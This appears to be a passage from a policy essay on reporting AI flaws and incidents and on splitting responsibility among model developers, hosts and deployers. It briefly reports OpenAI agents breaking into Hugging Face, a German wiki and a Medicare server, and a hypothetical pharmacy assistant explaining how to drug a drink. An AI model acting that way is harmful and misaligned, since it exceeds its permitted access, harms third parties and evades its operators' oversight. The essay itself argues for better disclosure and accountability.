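In the Medicare case, a developer warned the victim. Outsiders also have to warn developers, because they sometimes notice an incident first. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

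*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are far behind software companies, which have decades of practice in receiving reports from outsiders. It proposes three changes. Researchers should report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while looking for them. Companies should run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Someone should also pass each report on to everyone it may concern, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

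The pharmacy example shows why the third proposal matters. Suppose a researcher tells the pharmacy chain that its assistant explains how to drug a drink. The chain switches the assistant off and considers the matter closed. Nobody tells the other 30 businesses that use the same model, or the health-software firm, which goes on selling it. A coordinator who knew the model's origin could have sent the report to all of them on the same day.

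Longpre and colleagues also deliberately use "flaw" in a wide sense that covers more than security vulnerabilities. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for people who report security vulnerabilities. The assistant's answer involves no break-in or stolen data, so an employee who follows such a policy strictly might reject a report of it as out of scope.

A wide programme will attract thousands of reports about answers that people merely dislike, and someone has to read them. It also helps attackers when a flaw is published before every operator has fixed it, especially a flaw in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. A coordinator can reduce both problems by sorting the reports and agreeing on a publication date, as software security teams already do.

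Companies could also warn one another about incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nobody knows whether earlier disclosure would have protected Hugging Face, but it could have led other developers to search their own records for similar incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search, which it ran because of the Hugging Face incident.

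### Who should be responsible?

The main argument for holding developers responsible is that they know the most about their models. PM&C concludes that they have the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had the records linking a strange request on a government server to one of its agents. A developer can also fix a model once for everyone who uses it through the developer's servers, whereas deployers would each have to make their own fix.

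Deployers know the setting in which a model is used. The pharmacy chain knows that it sells sedatives, who visits its website and whether a pharmacist is available to take over a conversation. The company that published the weights may not know that the pharmacy exists. If the law held that company responsible for everything other people did with its model, it would probably stop publishing weights. But if the law held only the pharmacy responsible, the pharmacy would need AI expertise that few pharmacies have.

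Making every company responsible for a check can be worse than making one company responsible. Suppose a company that knows it is solely responsible for checking refusals would miss a fault 20% of the time. If three companies share the duty and each expects the others to do most of the checking, each might miss the fault 70% of the time. If their checks are independent, all three would miss it about 34% of the time (0.7^3). Three independent checks as thorough as the sole company's would all miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2^3), so sharing works well only if each company checks as thoroughly as it would alone.

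It is therefore better to give each company the specific tasks it is best placed to do. The model company should publish the requests it used to test refusals, so that others can repeat the test. The health-software firm should run that test after fine-tuning the model, because the firm made the change. The hosting company should keep a list of who uses each model and pass on every warning, even if it never reads a conversation. The pharmacy chain should read its customers' complaints and be able to switch the assistant off the same day.

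The hosting company's task is the most likely to be left unassigned. EU law places few duties on a company that only runs other people's models, and ETSI's standard doesn't mention passing a warning about one customer's system to another customer. The pharmacy chain can put this duty in its contract. Before launch, it can also test the arrangement by sending each supplier a harmless warning and timing how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act.
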